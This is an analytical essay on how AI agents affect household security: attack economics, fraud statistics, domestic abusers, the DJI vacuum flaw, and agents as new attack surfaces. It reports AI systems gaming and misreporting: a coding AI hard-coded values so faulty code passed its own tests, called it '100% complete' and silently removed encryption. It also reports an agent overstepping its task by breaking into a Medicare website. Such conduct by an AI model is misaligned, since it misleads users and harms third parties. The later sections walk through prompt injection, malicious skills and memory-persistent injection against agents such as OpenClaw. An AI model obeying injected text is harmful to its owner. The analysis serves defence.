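Researching one person for a few dollars is cheap, but researching a million people would cost millions. At $2 each, the $2,800 from the spam campaign would pay for research on 1,400 people. That is tiny compared with 350 million and only about four times as many as the minimum-wage worker could reach, although the agent's research may be much better.

Suppose agents carrying out the dog's-name attack could find the dog's name for 30% of people instead of 1%, and the bank username for 30% as well. These figures are invented and probably generous. The attack would then work on 900 people in every million instead of one. But the searches would cost $2 million, and 900 accounts with $100 in each contain only $90,000. To make a profit, the criminal would have to take an average of more than $2,200 from each account.

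Cheap agents make it worth attacking people with less money, though not everyone. When a search costs $2, the threshold is $2,200, and plenty of households have more than that in the bank. If the cost fell to two cents, the threshold would be $22.

An attacker can also save money by choosing targets better. In Herley's analysis, the rarer profitable victims are, the harder they are to find. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even, he must find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among profitable people as among the rest. Mammography has been improved for decades, yet a positive result is only about 14.5 times as common among women who have breast cancer as among women who don't.

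If agents cut the total cost of an attempt to a hundredth, attackers could break even with one success in 2,000 attempts, and could pick targets by a feature only five times as common among victims as among other people. The saving is probably smaller, because total cost includes getting the money out, which agents have not made much cheaper. Even so, crude clues such as occupation may become good enough for choosing targets.

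This makes Ruth a more likely target than Daniel. She has to advertise that she is a bookkeeper to find clients, and her email account gives access to the payrolls of several businesses, which matter far more to an attacker than her own savings. A gang that once researched only the finance departments of large companies might now find it worthwhile to spend a few dollars targeting her.

Attackers were also once too few to look at everyone. Herley pointed out that even with two million online criminals, there would be 1,000 internet users for each one. That limit is weaker now. BabidiGhost's agent tried 19,979 servers in four weeks, although they all ran the same program, so trying them took much less work than studying that many different households would.

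### What the fraud figures show

Most people encounter online crime through a scam rather than a break-in, and scams also take labour. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains why so many scam emails tell an implausible story. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence, and most people who reply never pay. An absurd story discourages all but the most trusting people from replying. A language model can handle the correspondence cheaply, so a scammer who uses one can tell a believable story and accept more replies from people who never pay. Ruth and Daniel may then see fewer obvious scams.

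The best official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which included a section on AI for the first time in its report for 2025. The center received 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Losses from all complaints came to $20.877 billion. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 1,008,597 complaints in total, up from 859,532 the year before.

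AI featured in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The average loss in these cases was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints, but the type of scam may explain the difference. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, where victims tend to lose large sums anyway. Investment scams cost victims $8.6 billion in total, and the FBI connected only about 7% of that with AI.

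These figures are probably too low, as the FBI acknowledges. Victims usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages, and many never report the crime. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) describes a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings to a scammer and was too ashamed to tell most of his family. The same article puts reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion and mentions estimates that the true total exceeds $500 billion a year. Such estimates deserve some suspicion, since Herley notes that earlier, widely circulated ones were wrong by orders of magnitude.

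The larger problem for the argument about agents is how much the term "AI" covers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* quotes the FBI's concern about synthetic content that is easier to make and harder to detect, which could be a cloned voice or a fake video with no agent involved. The data also stop before the agent campaigns of 2026, and a first year of figures can't show a trend. The figures are good evidence that criminals already use AI to deceive individuals, but they provide almost no evidence about whether agents have changed who the victims are.

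They do suggest that Ruth's job matters. The complaint centre (IC3) lists $3 billion in losses from business email compromise, second only to investment scams. In this type of fraud, criminals take over or imitate a business email account to redirect payments.

### Whether a defence that stops one attacker stops them all

If the anonymous commenter on Schneier on Security is right that a defence against one script kiddie stops them all, then only the cost of attacks matters, not the number of attackers.

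The comment is correct about attackers who all do the same thing, because a defense that stops one of them stops the rest. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) similarly says that the automated attacks that have existed so far typically all fail or all succeed against any given target.

Suppose attackers try different things, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, that chance is about 1% for ten attempts and 63% for 1,000. More attempts can therefore make a defence inadequate even if each one is no more likely to succeed.

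| Attempts | Identical attempts | Independent attempts | Independent attempts, with a second defence that fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 1.0% |

The last column illustrates Lohn's main result, which is more encouraging. If an attacker has to get past two defences that fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances of failing. A second defence that fails one time in 100 therefore makes up for 100 times as many attempts. Attackers have to multiply their attempts again to offset each layer the defender adds.

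A household may not get the full benefit, because its defences often fail together. For example, Ruth's other passwords are no extra protection against someone who already controls her email account. She also has fewer layers to add than the companies Lohn mainly has in mind.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so a defence they have beaten stays beaten. The defender then has to notice them before they finish. In one of his examples, a system has 15 defences, each taking about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. Even with 100,000 attackers, the chance that any of them gets through unnoticed is below 5%. But if the chance of noticing is zero, as it roughly is for Ruth and Daniel's unwatched router, then under his formula anyone who keeps trying is certain to succeed.

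### Attackers who share a model

Agents vary their attacks more than a worm or a downloaded script does, but a thousand attackers using the same agent will tend to try similar things because they all rely on the same model, trained on the same data.

If one router in 1,000 had a flaw that a certain model always found, and the model could not break into any others, one attempt on a randomly chosen router would have a 0.1% chance of success, as in the earlier calculation. A thousand attempts on it would still have only a 0.1% chance of getting in, because the router either has the flaw or doesn't, so the anonymous commenter would be right after all.

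The tests on Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, looked rather like this, since GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Running the older model many more times might have achieved little. The cryptocurrency exchange withstood more than 180 of BabidiGhost's attack scripts, which also suggests that repeated attempts from one source are less likely to produce a success than the same number of independent attempts.

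Real attackers probably fall somewhere in between. Models make some of their choices at random, people give them different instructions and tools, and an agent that fails can change its approach. If 1,000 attempts amounted to only 20 independent ones, the chance of a break-in would be about 2% instead of 63%. Nobody has a good estimate of how many independent attempts a household faces, so the formula can't be used to calculate Ruth and Daniel's actual risk.

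Florêncio and Herley observed that attackers who use the same method break into the same accounts, which lowers each attacker's profit but is bad for the account owners. The commenter on Schneier on Security made a similar point, that if one attacker can get in and doesn't block the way in afterwards, they all can. If many attackers use the same popular model, they could therefore leave most households alone but all be able to attack the same few.

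Attackers who fail to break into a household with one AI model may succeed with the next. A new model can produce attacks that the old one never would have, however many times it was used, and thousands of people may get access to it in the same week. For a router that no longer gets updates, the risk may depend more on how many better models are released while it is still plugged in than on how many people use them. Ruth and Daniel have decided to leave theirs until next year, which gives attackers time to try several more models on it.

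## Partners, relatives and customers who already have access

Most careless people escape thieves because robbing them isn't worth the trouble, but that doesn't protect a woman from a jealous husband, who has one target and isn't after money. He may also know her passcode and pay for her phone. But people like him already do serious harm without technical skill, so it isn't obvious that an agent makes them more dangerous. An agent probably helps him little while the couple share devices and accounts, and more once she has left and set up new ones.

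### Abuse through the ordinary screens

*When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) uses the term technology-facilitated abuse for stalking, monitoring, harassing, threatening or controlling someone with digital technology. In *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues described how partners do this. They held 11 focus groups in New York City with 39 survivors, all women, and interviewed 50 professionals who help survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. Only one survivor still lived with her abuser.

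Many abusers had access from the start. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's phone, and 27 described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often through a family phone plan. In at least ten cases the abuser gave a phone to the couple's child, through which he could learn what was happening in the mother's home after she left. Other abusers learned passwords while the relationship was good. When participants said "hacking", they usually meant that the abuser had guessed a password or answered the security questions, as Daniel's former wife could.

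Freed and colleagues call this kind of attacker "UI-bound", after the user interface. The attacker logs in as a legitimate user, or forces the victim to log in, and then uses the victim's own screens and permissions without looking for a flaw in the software. Even the most advanced attacks in the study needed only ready-made tools, such as spyware from an app store or a website that disguises who sent a text message.

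The study is strong evidence that simple methods do great harm, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. Victims often couldn't tell how the abuser got his information. Fifteen participants suspected spyware, but Freed and colleagues heard of only three confirmed cases.

Friends and relatives can be insiders, as well as partners. *Characterizing Everyday Misuse of Smart Home Devices* (2023) surveyed 100 people and then another 483 about harmful, unauthorised use of smart devices by all three groups. The boy at school could also be an insider if Ruth and Daniel's son had ever lent him a phone or told him the wifi password.

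### Abusers who get their ideas from the product

Abusers might stick to the ordinary screens because they can't do anything else or because they don't need to. In *Spy-oT*, Turk and Hutchings (2025) gave internet-connected household devices to 25 people at two two-hour events and asked them to look for abusive uses while thinking aloud. Of the 45 first approaches recorded, 23 began with the device's screens and settings, 19 with the physical device, and only three with an idea that the participant then tried to carry out.

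The participants' technical expertise varied, but Turk and Hutchings report that all of them focused on non-technical attacks. They found ways to send upsetting messages, lock other people out, alter calendars, and watch or listen through the devices.

Some participants suggested technical attacks, most of which would not have worked. One idea was to infect a device through its charging port, but the port carried no data. Another was to disable a device with an electromagnetic pulse, which the researchers dismissed as unrealistic. An agent wouldn't help with either. A third idea was to build a malicious app. One obstacle was that copying and modifying an existing app takes a lot of skill, which an agent could plausibly supply.

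Turk and Hutchings propose calling such an abuser a functionality-enabled adversary, someone who discovers harmful uses by trying out a product's features and then chooses the easy ones. The older term describes the limits on what an abuser can do, and the new one adds how he finds harmful uses. It implies that companies should reconsider the features themselves, and Turk and Hutchings single out activity logs and the settings that determine who can control a device.

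The participants had only two hours with an unfamiliar gadget, and they were imagining a victim. A real abuser may have months and a strong motive, so he could get further than they did.

An AI model might also change how people discover abusive uses of household devices. An abuser who wants to know when his wife is home could ask which of the family's devices would help, instead of trying every feature himself. The experiment didn't test this, but such help would make abuse easier even without a technical attack.

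### When the administrator is the threat

Computer security normally aims to protect users by keeping attackers out. Hutchings argues in *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox* that this fails in an abusive home, where the attacker may be the person who pays the bill and administers the account. He can often add or remove users, read the logs and restrict what everyone else can do. Making the account harder to break into doesn't help his victim, because he already has access.

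This is hard to fix because software can't reliably distinguish care from control. A father checking that his daughter has reached school may use the same map as a man who wants to know whom his wife is meeting, and removing the map would stop both. Hutchings points out that notifying people that they are being tracked does little if the abuser controls the devices. She wants companies to assume that an administrator may be hostile and to make secret monitoring difficult, even if the product becomes less convenient.

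Households, like companies, can overlook the threat from people who already have access. Ruth and Daniel wrote their threat model together, so it was unlikely to list either of them as a threat.

In *Threat Me Right*, Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025) offer designers a checklist called HARMS for finding such threats. They intend it for use alongside technical checklists such as Microsoft's STRIDE, which covers spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service and escalation of privilege. STRIDE mainly covers attacks on a system, whereas HARMS covers the harm one person can do to another through it. Turk and colleagues tried both on a smart speaker.

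| Part of HARMS | Example with a smart speaker | Closest part of STRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Setting alarms to go off late at night | None |
| Access and infiltration | Giving spoken commands that run through the owner's account | Spoofing, escalation of privilege |
| Restrictions | Giving another adult a child's account | Denial of service |
| Manipulation and tampering | Deleting appointments so that a partner doubts her memory | Tampering |
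| Surveillance | Listening in through the speaker, or reading its history | Information disclosure |

Harassment has no counterpart in STRIDE because a speaker that sounds an alarm at three in the morning is working perfectly.

The STRIDE analysis also found attacks that the HARMS analysis had missed, such as disconnecting the mute button inside the speaker or installing malicious software through a fake update. These attacks take expertise. An agent might help someone who previously used only the ordinary features carry out some of the software attacks, but it couldn't physically disconnect the button.

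HARMS hasn't yet had a demanding test. Turk and colleagues applied the checklist to one device themselves, and didn't compare design teams that used it with teams that didn't. The case for trying it is that companies often notice abuse late. *Prevention of Interpersonal HARMS Through Threat Modelling* (Turk and Talas, 2026) gives the example of trackers for lost keys and bags. Their makers developed protections against stalking after widespread press coverage, and the first attempts had faults.

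*Children Are Not the Enemy* (2026) counts any feature through which someone can contact or monitor a child as part of the attack surface, even a dashboard for parents. By that definition, a family's attack surface includes many features that work as the manufacturer intended and were there before anyone in the house had an AI agent.

### One abuser with and without an agent

In this invented example, Mark set up the phones, cloud storage and cameras he shares with his wife, Leila, and administers all the accounts. Leila also has a private email account. Mark isn't a programmer, but he installs an agent that can write software, search records and keep working while he sleeps.

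| | Mark alone | Mark with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the shared accounts | He is the administrator | The same |
| Following Leila's location | He looks at the map when he thinks of it | A program watches all day and alerts him if her routine changes |
| Reading messages and logs | He skims them for an evening | The agent reads years of them and answers his questions |
| Limits built into an app | He sees what the app shows him | The agent may be able to retrieve or keep more |
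| Leila's private email | He guesses the password or forces her to reveal it | The agent may find another way in, if the provider doesn't stop it |
| Threats, violence and control of money | Available to him | The same |

The largest change is how much Mark can read and understand. Spyware could already record somebody all day, but a person then had to review the recordings. The search that uncovered an affair in Enron's emails was too expensive for a blackmailer, who would have had to search everyone's mail to find one victim. Mark has only one person's mail to search, so even at the old prices he would have paid tens of dollars, and he doesn't need to recoup the money.

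He may also draw worse conclusions than before. If the agent wrongly tells him that Leila is having an affair, he might believe it. He is violent, and she would have to convince him that the agent was wrong.

Software that an agent writes for one person could be harder to find than commercial spyware, because it wouldn't be on a scanner's list of known products. The agent would probably keep a transcript that the police could use as evidence. But Mark controls the computer where the transcript is stored, and nine of the survivors in Freed and colleagues' study said their abusers had found and deleted evidence.

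The agent doesn't change Mark's motive, his legal ownership of the phones or Leila's dependence on his income, and it doesn't make locking him out any safer for her. Freed and colleagues warn that removing an abuser's access can provoke worse violence, a risk people rarely have to consider when they lock out a thief.

### Why extra ability may matter little

Most of Mark's power over Leila comes from the rows of the table that agents don't change, which is a serious objection to the idea that agents change the threat from partners. An abuser who knows the passcode or can demand the phone doesn't need anyone to break its encryption. Freed and colleagues therefore concluded that defenders should concentrate on the simple, effective attacks that average computer users can carry out.

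The experiment with household devices strengthens the objection. The experts didn't choose more technical attacks than the beginners did, which suggests that lack of skill wasn't what held people back. If Mark had an expert's abilities, he might not use them either.

But those experts chose easy attacks when they would have had to do the technical work themselves, and an agent changes which attacks are easy. An expert might have needed a weekend to write a program that saves every camera recording, which is much more effort than opening the app. Asking an agent to write it could take a few minutes. So people who prefer the easiest method might start using technical ones, although the experiment didn't test whether they would.

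The objection is also weaker after a separation. Professionals told Freed and colleagues that one of the first things they advise is to get a phone the abuser doesn't own. An interface-bound adversary then has no device to log in to, and getting access starts to depend on technical skill. Hutchings writes that the end of a relationship is often the most dangerous time for a victim, so this would be a bad time for an abuser to gain new abilities.

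New accounts never fully protected survivors. At least seven in the 2018 study said the abuser always got back in, whatever accounts they opened. Agents probably make this worse for some accounts than for others. A second login step might keep Mark's agent out of Leila's new email account, but a cheap camera in her new flat could be an easier target.

Mark may also try to find out where Leila has gone. Lermen and colleagues used an agent to identify pseudonymous writers without telling it in advance who the writers might be. Mark knows Leila's job, friends and favourite phrases, so he would start with much more information.

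### How chatbots answer abusers

*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested six chatbots on 21 December 2025. Each chatbot received 1,600 requests for a short first-person message justifying digital abuse, such as tracking a woman or threatening her online. Gemini 3 Flash and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen refused fewer than 1%. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%.

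The two stricter models were more lenient when the woman was the user's partner. Lyu and colleagues wrote 300 pairs of requests that were identical except that one referred to a partner and the other to a stranger or acquaintance. ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often with the partner version, and Claude 10.8 times as often. The researchers favoured scenarios where models had already complied, so these ratios may not apply to requests in general. But the pattern also holds in the full set, where Claude complied with 30 of 320 requests about a wife or live-in partner and one of 320 about a stranger.

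Claude was weakest on monitoring, which accounted for 37 of the 54 requests it didn't refuse. Most of its answers included a warning but still gave the user the justification he had asked for.

The models could apparently recognise the harm. All six refused almost every time when Lyu and colleagues began a request with a notice that the answer would be judged under a European law on violence against women, but an abuser is unlikely to add that notice. When criticised for complying, the models acknowledged the harm, but ChatGPT and Claude nearly always complied again when the researchers repeated the request in a new conversation.

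This is only indirect evidence about agents, because writing an excuse is a different task from writing a tracking program. Newer models may also behave differently. The result is still worrying because abusers will naturally mention the relationship, which the study suggests could make a model more willing to help.

In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to technical help. They put 193 questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots for survivors, Ruth and Aimee. Fifty-four of the questions seemed to come from abusers, including one about which spyware worked on a particular iPhone. Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of these, and all four chatbots gave some answers that could assist an abuser.

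The two-thirds figure is imprecise because it may represent only four answers. The researchers reviewed Ruth's and Aimee's answers to a sample of 49 questions, and only six of those questions were of this kind. The prompt for GPT-4o also introduced the user as a victim of abuse, which makes the model's helpfulness more understandable, but an abuser could falsely claim the same thing.

Victims can use these tools too, but experts found shortcomings in 86% of the answers to victims' questions. The chatbots often failed to warn that changing a setting might alert or provoke the abuser, even though GPT-4o and Claude were prompted to give solutions that prioritised safety. These were older models, and better ones may give better advice. Even a perfect answer could put Leila in danger if Mark reads her chat history.

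Mark might not need to lie to get an agent's help. The man in Addis Ababa had to pretend he had permission to attack companies, whereas Mark can truthfully say he administers the account and wants a permanent copy of his camera's recordings. A worried homeowner might make the same request, so guardrails designed to detect malicious intent would have little evidence of it.

None of these studies includes observations of an agent carrying out a task for an abuser, so they don't show whether a current coding agent would build what Mark wants, whether he would persist when it stalled, or how many people like him have tried. Police, support services and AI companies may each have part of the answer. Reported cases will probably understate the problem, because victims who can't tell whether their phone has spyware are even less likely to know that an agent wrote it.

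### Customers who leave the app

Companies also rely on people with legitimate access to use only the official interface. A robot vacuum, for example, comes with an app that requests data about that vacuum from the manufacturer's server. The server should check that the customer is entitled to the data. If it doesn't, customers may never notice, because the app requests only their own data. Requesting anything else would take different software, which most customers couldn't have written.

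In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* describes how he used Claude Code to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and then made his own remote-control app. The app used the token that identified him as the owner of his vacuum, but the servers also gave him access to about 7,000 other people's vacuums.

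During a demonstration for The Verge, Azdoufal's laptop catalogued 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries in nine minutes. Using only the serial number of a vacuum that a Verge journalist had been reviewing, Azdoufal could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left. His laptop, in another country, then produced an accurate floor plan of the journalist's home. Azdoufal said he had also been able to look and listen through the vacuums' cameras and microphones, which he had tested with a friend, but DJI had blocked that access before the demonstration.

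DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says that the company discovered the flaw during a routine review in late January, that two independent researchers then reported it, and that there was no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it first. DJI also told The Verge that it had fixed the flaw, but about half an hour later the demonstration showed thousands of vacuums still reporting to his laptop. The company later said that its first update hadn't reached every server.

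Azdoufal isn't a typical beginner. He leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, calls him a software engineer, though Azdoufal told The Verge that he isn't a security professional. His case shows that an agent can help a technically confident customer get far into a system he doesn't specialise in, but not that Ruth would have got as far.

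Schneier (2026), in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum*, commented that internet-connected devices are "horribly insecure, but we already knew that", which fits the premise that agents expose existing weaknesses. The manufacturer's threat model still had a gap if it covered outsiders who might break in but not customers who might write their own app. Each buyer receives a genuine token with the product, and more and more buyers can use an agent to find out what else that token gives them access to.

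Customers may also do this by accident. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a study of coding agents that control physical devices, separates malicious users from people with a legitimate goal who don't realise that their request will cause harm, and says that the agent should notice the risk for the second group. Azdoufal was in that group. He wanted to play with his own vacuum, so a model that refused only malicious requests would have had no reason to refuse his.

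If Ruth and Daniel had owned one of the other vacuums, they could have done very little to protect themselves. The weakness was on DJI's servers, so a strong password wouldn't have helped, and DJI's fix didn't require owners to do anything. They would have had to decide before buying whether they wanted a vacuum with a camera and a microphone in their home.

Azdoufal found another weakness that matters more to someone like Leila. He could watch his own vacuum's live video without entering its security PIN, and he said DJI still hadn't fixed this when The Verge published its article. In a shared home, the PIN could be what prevents one person from watching another.

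## The agent as a new weak point for its owner

Attackers have improved, but the entry points they can use against Ruth and Daniel have stayed the same, partly because neither of them owns an agent. Suppose Daniel installs OpenClaw on the family's only laptop to deal with his mail, and connects it to his email account, his calendar and the app he uses to chat with friends. The claim that the family's attack surface doesn't change assumed that they would add nothing to it, but Daniel has added a program that reads messages from strangers and acts in his name.

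This is the main objection to the argument's conclusion, and for people like Daniel it is correct. It's harder to say how much danger he has added. Researchers have found many ways to attack agents like his, but there is much less evidence about how often anyone uses those attacks on private individuals.

### How prompt injection works

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts an instruction in an email, a web page or a shared document that an agent reads. The agent's language model receives this text in the same input as the owner's request and the developer's rules, and has to distinguish commands from other text. If the model treats the attacker's instruction as part of its task, the agent carries it out with whatever access the owner has granted. An ordinary mail program can display the words "delete everything" without deleting anything, because it keeps its own instructions separate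 from the messages it handles.

The attacker doesn't need Daniel's password and may not need much technical skill, since an injection can be an ordinary English sentence. Daniel's former wife knows his email address and what his usual correspondence looks like. Besides guessing his security answers, she could now try writing to his agent.

She might well fail, because models often ignore crude attempts. OpenClaw also puts markers around outside text and adds a warning for the model. But *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which attackers often got past such protections by adapting their wording.

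Krebs on Security quotes the programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads content from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

| What the agent can do | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out | What an injected instruction might cause |
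|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and answer his mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent forwards his mail to a stranger |
| Read and file his mail, with no other connection | Yes | Yes | No | The agent hides or deletes messages |
| Browse the web, with no access to his files or accounts | No | Yes | Yes | The agent gives him false information |

Most people who want an assistant for their mail want the first arrangement. The second prevents theft but not destruction, which Willison's rule doesn't cover. Ruth and Daniel cared more about losing their photographs than about anyone seeing them, so for them an agent that can only delete files could be worse than one that can only leak files. Their backup disk would help, unless it was plugged into the laptop when the agent deleted the files.

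In early 2026 a prompt injection led to the installation of OpenClaw on thousands of computers. The developers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, had set up a Claude session to sort problem reports filed on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anyone could file a report, and the system didn't properly check titles for hostile content. On 28 January an attacker filed a report whose title looked like a performance report but contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker then exploited several more flaws to get a malicious package into an official Cline update.

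The owners of those computers hadn't agreed to install OpenClaw, which had full access to their systems. They had only trusted an update to a product they already used. But the injection was just the first step, and better checks on what went into the update might have stopped the attack.

### Skills from public marketplaces

Owners can extend an agent with skills, which are folders of written instructions that sometimes include programs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and that several dozen products have adopted it. Public marketplaces offer hundreds of thousands of skills, and the major marketplaces don't require a security review.

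A malicious skill is harder for an agent to recognise than a malicious email. A command in a stranger's email is suspicious because the agent only has to read the email, not obey it. But a skill consists entirely of instructions, which the owner installed for the agent to follow.

The plugins that OpenAI offered for ChatGPT in 2023 ran on their makers' servers, could do only what their makers had declared, and had to pass a review before publication. But only programmers could write them, few people used them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. By contrast, anyone who can write clear instructions can publish a skill for an agent, and on many agents the skill's programs run on the owner's computer with the owner's permissions.

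Li and colleagues cite a scan of 42,447 skills, published in January 2026, that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. Vulnerabilities may result from carelessness, but some skills were deliberately harmful. In February, attackers compromised at least 1,184 skills in a major marketplace and used them to steal passwords. Another campaign reached more than 1.7 million installations in July before anyone disrupted it. It collected login keys from programmers' computers and from automated systems that build software, so few of the people affected were likely to be beginners. Their number was probably much smaller than 1.7 million, because automated systems may install the same skill repeatedly.

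In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what a skill can do once installed. They traced the code of 11 open-source agents, including OpenClaw, from the point where each agent reads a skill to the points where it runs a command, opens a file or contacts a website. They then wrote plausible skills containing a unique marker and ran the agents to see whether the marker reached any of those operations. If it did, they checked separately that the skill could cause harm.

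This uncovered 104 vulnerabilities. In one test on OpenClaw, the user only asked the agent to use a skill and follow its instructions, and the agent ran a command that the skill's author had chosen. The command was harmless, but the author could have chosen almost any other.

The researchers also ran 633 real skills from public marketplaces in 2,963 trials. In 743 of them (25.1%), the agent followed one of the vulnerable paths. This means that ordinary skills often lead agents to perform the operations that a malicious author would want to control, not that a quarter of skills are malicious or that a quarter of attacks would succeed. With small edits, Wang and colleagues turned 15 of these skills into complete attacks. They also mention an audit by other researchers that identified 157 malicious skills in circulation, so the share known to be malicious is far below either 25.1% or 26.1%.

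Daniel may not choose which skill his agent uses for a job. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) describes agents that choose from a collection by reading each skill's description and requested permissions before they see its instructions. An attacker could put false endorsements in the description, or publish many versions of one skill to crowd out honest ones. A skill that was safe when Daniel installed it could also become harmful in a later update.

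### Instructions that stay in memory

OpenClaw keeps notes for later use, so an injection can outlast the conversation it arrived in, which makes it harder to deal with. Maloyan and Namiot examined OpenClaw's code as of 27 April 2026 to see how an attacker could exploit this.

In the main example, a stranger emails the owner a tip about setting up a "daily health check". The email includes a web address that the stranger controls. The agent summarises the email and saves the summary, with the address, in its memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email. The agent finds the summary and creates a scheduled job that sends its results to the stranger. OpenClaw allows this because the request came from the owner.

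Security researchers call this a confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Deleting the email afterwards would not help, because the address is already in the agent's memory and the scheduled job. The stranger doesn't have to do anything after the first message, so the owner might have trouble connecting the two events.

Maloyan and Namiot confirmed in the code that OpenClaw permits the main steps, but they haven't yet measured how often such an attack works. The health-check attack also requires the owner to have allowed scheduled jobs and outgoing connections, which the default permissions don't include. In another example, a remembered email later causes the agent to send private information to the attacker. The default permissions would be enough for that, but the researchers haven't established that the agent would retrieve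 the email at the right moment or follow its instructions.

### What a beginner leaves switched on

Some of OpenClaw's default settings are fairly cautious. According to Maloyan and Namiot, it handles group chats in an isolated area without access to the owner's working files and asks for confirmation the first time it uses each tool. But in conversations with its owner, it can use the rest of the computer, and its memory is on by default.

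Approving a tool only once is weak protection against an injection. Suppose that on Monday Daniel approves the agent's email tool so that it can answer his dentist. If an injected instruction leads the agent to email his bank statements to a stranger on Friday, it won't ask him again. Even when the agent does ask, he may see which tool it wants to use but not that the address came from a stranger's email.

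Skills have a similar problem. Li and colleagues describe how one approval can let a skill read and write files, download code and open network connections from then on. In December 2025, researchers demonstrated this by running real ransomware through a skill. Eight of the 11 agents that Wang and colleagues tested have adjustable approval settings, but these don't always make the owner safer. One OpenClaw setting automatically trusts any program that comes inside an installed skill.

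These studies examine what the software allows rather than what beginners choose. James Wilson, technology editor of the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that he wouldn't be comfortable using such an agent without first isolating it from the rest of his computer. He thinks a lot of people just install it on their laptop and start using it. This is one specialist's impression, but it is plausible because isolating a program takes some of the expertise the agent was supposed to make unnecessary.

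Firmer evidence shows that some owners make serious mistakes. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet in a quick search. Anyone who reached a misconfigured one could read the agent's stored passwords and keys, download months of private messages and write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name. An intruder could also alter what the agent showed its owner, so Daniel couldn't rely on asking the agent whether something was wrong. O'Reilly's search doesn't show what proportion of owners make this mistake, and hundreds may be a small share of OpenClaw's users.

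Beginners probably keep the default settings until something doesn't work, and then grant the agent whatever permission fixes it. For example, a user who wants a summary of their mail every morning has to allow scheduled jobs. Each permission may be reasonable when the user grants it, but they are unlikely to review all the agent's permissions together a few months later.

### Software that its owner cannot check

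Agents also let people create programs they could not have written themselves, and each program that others can reach is a new entry point for attackers. In *Bad Vibes*, the campaign group Privacy International describes giving AI coding tools to an experienced programmer and a novice.

The programmer built a messaging server, a program for sending messages through it, and a health app. All three had serious faults. Every copy of the server would have had the same identity keys. The messaging program at first sent everything unencrypted. When the programmer pointed this out, the AI invented its own encryption, which specialists consider a bad idea, and later tried an outdated standard. The AI also removed the encryption without saying so when asked to fix it, and the program still appeared to work. The health app stored passwords without a salt, the random data that makes stolen passwords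 harder to crack.

With an AI's help, a novice built a website where people could log in and review hiking trails. The AI's explanations were vague or full of jargon, and it did not readily admit mistakes even when the novice asked directly. The site seemed to work, but the novice couldn't tell whether it was secure.

This isn't a fair test of whether novices produce worse software, because it involved only one novice and one programmer, who built different things. All the specific security flaws that Privacy International describes are in the programmer's projects. The more useful finding is that the programmer could recognise missing encryption and object to it, whereas a novice might have released the same program without noticing.

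For example, Ruth might ask an agent to build a page where her clients can upload their payroll files. She could check that uploading works, but probably not whether one client could open another's files. Professionals also make this mistake, as DJI did with its vacuums. The page would be open to the whole internet, though it might be no worse than email if her clients currently send the files that way. The people with the most to lose would be her clients' employees, who may never have heard of the page.

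Better models may reduce this problem, since AI is already very good at finding flaws in software. Ruth could ask a second agent to check the page, if she thought of it, but she would still have trouble judging its answer. The programmer's AI called the messaging server "100% complete" and, when asked to test its own work, hard-coded values so that the faulty code would pass.

### An agent that oversteps its task

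An agent can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Mitchell (2026), in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*, reports that the agent was on a test run that involved researching public spending on medicines. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that there was no indication it had reached patients' personal details.

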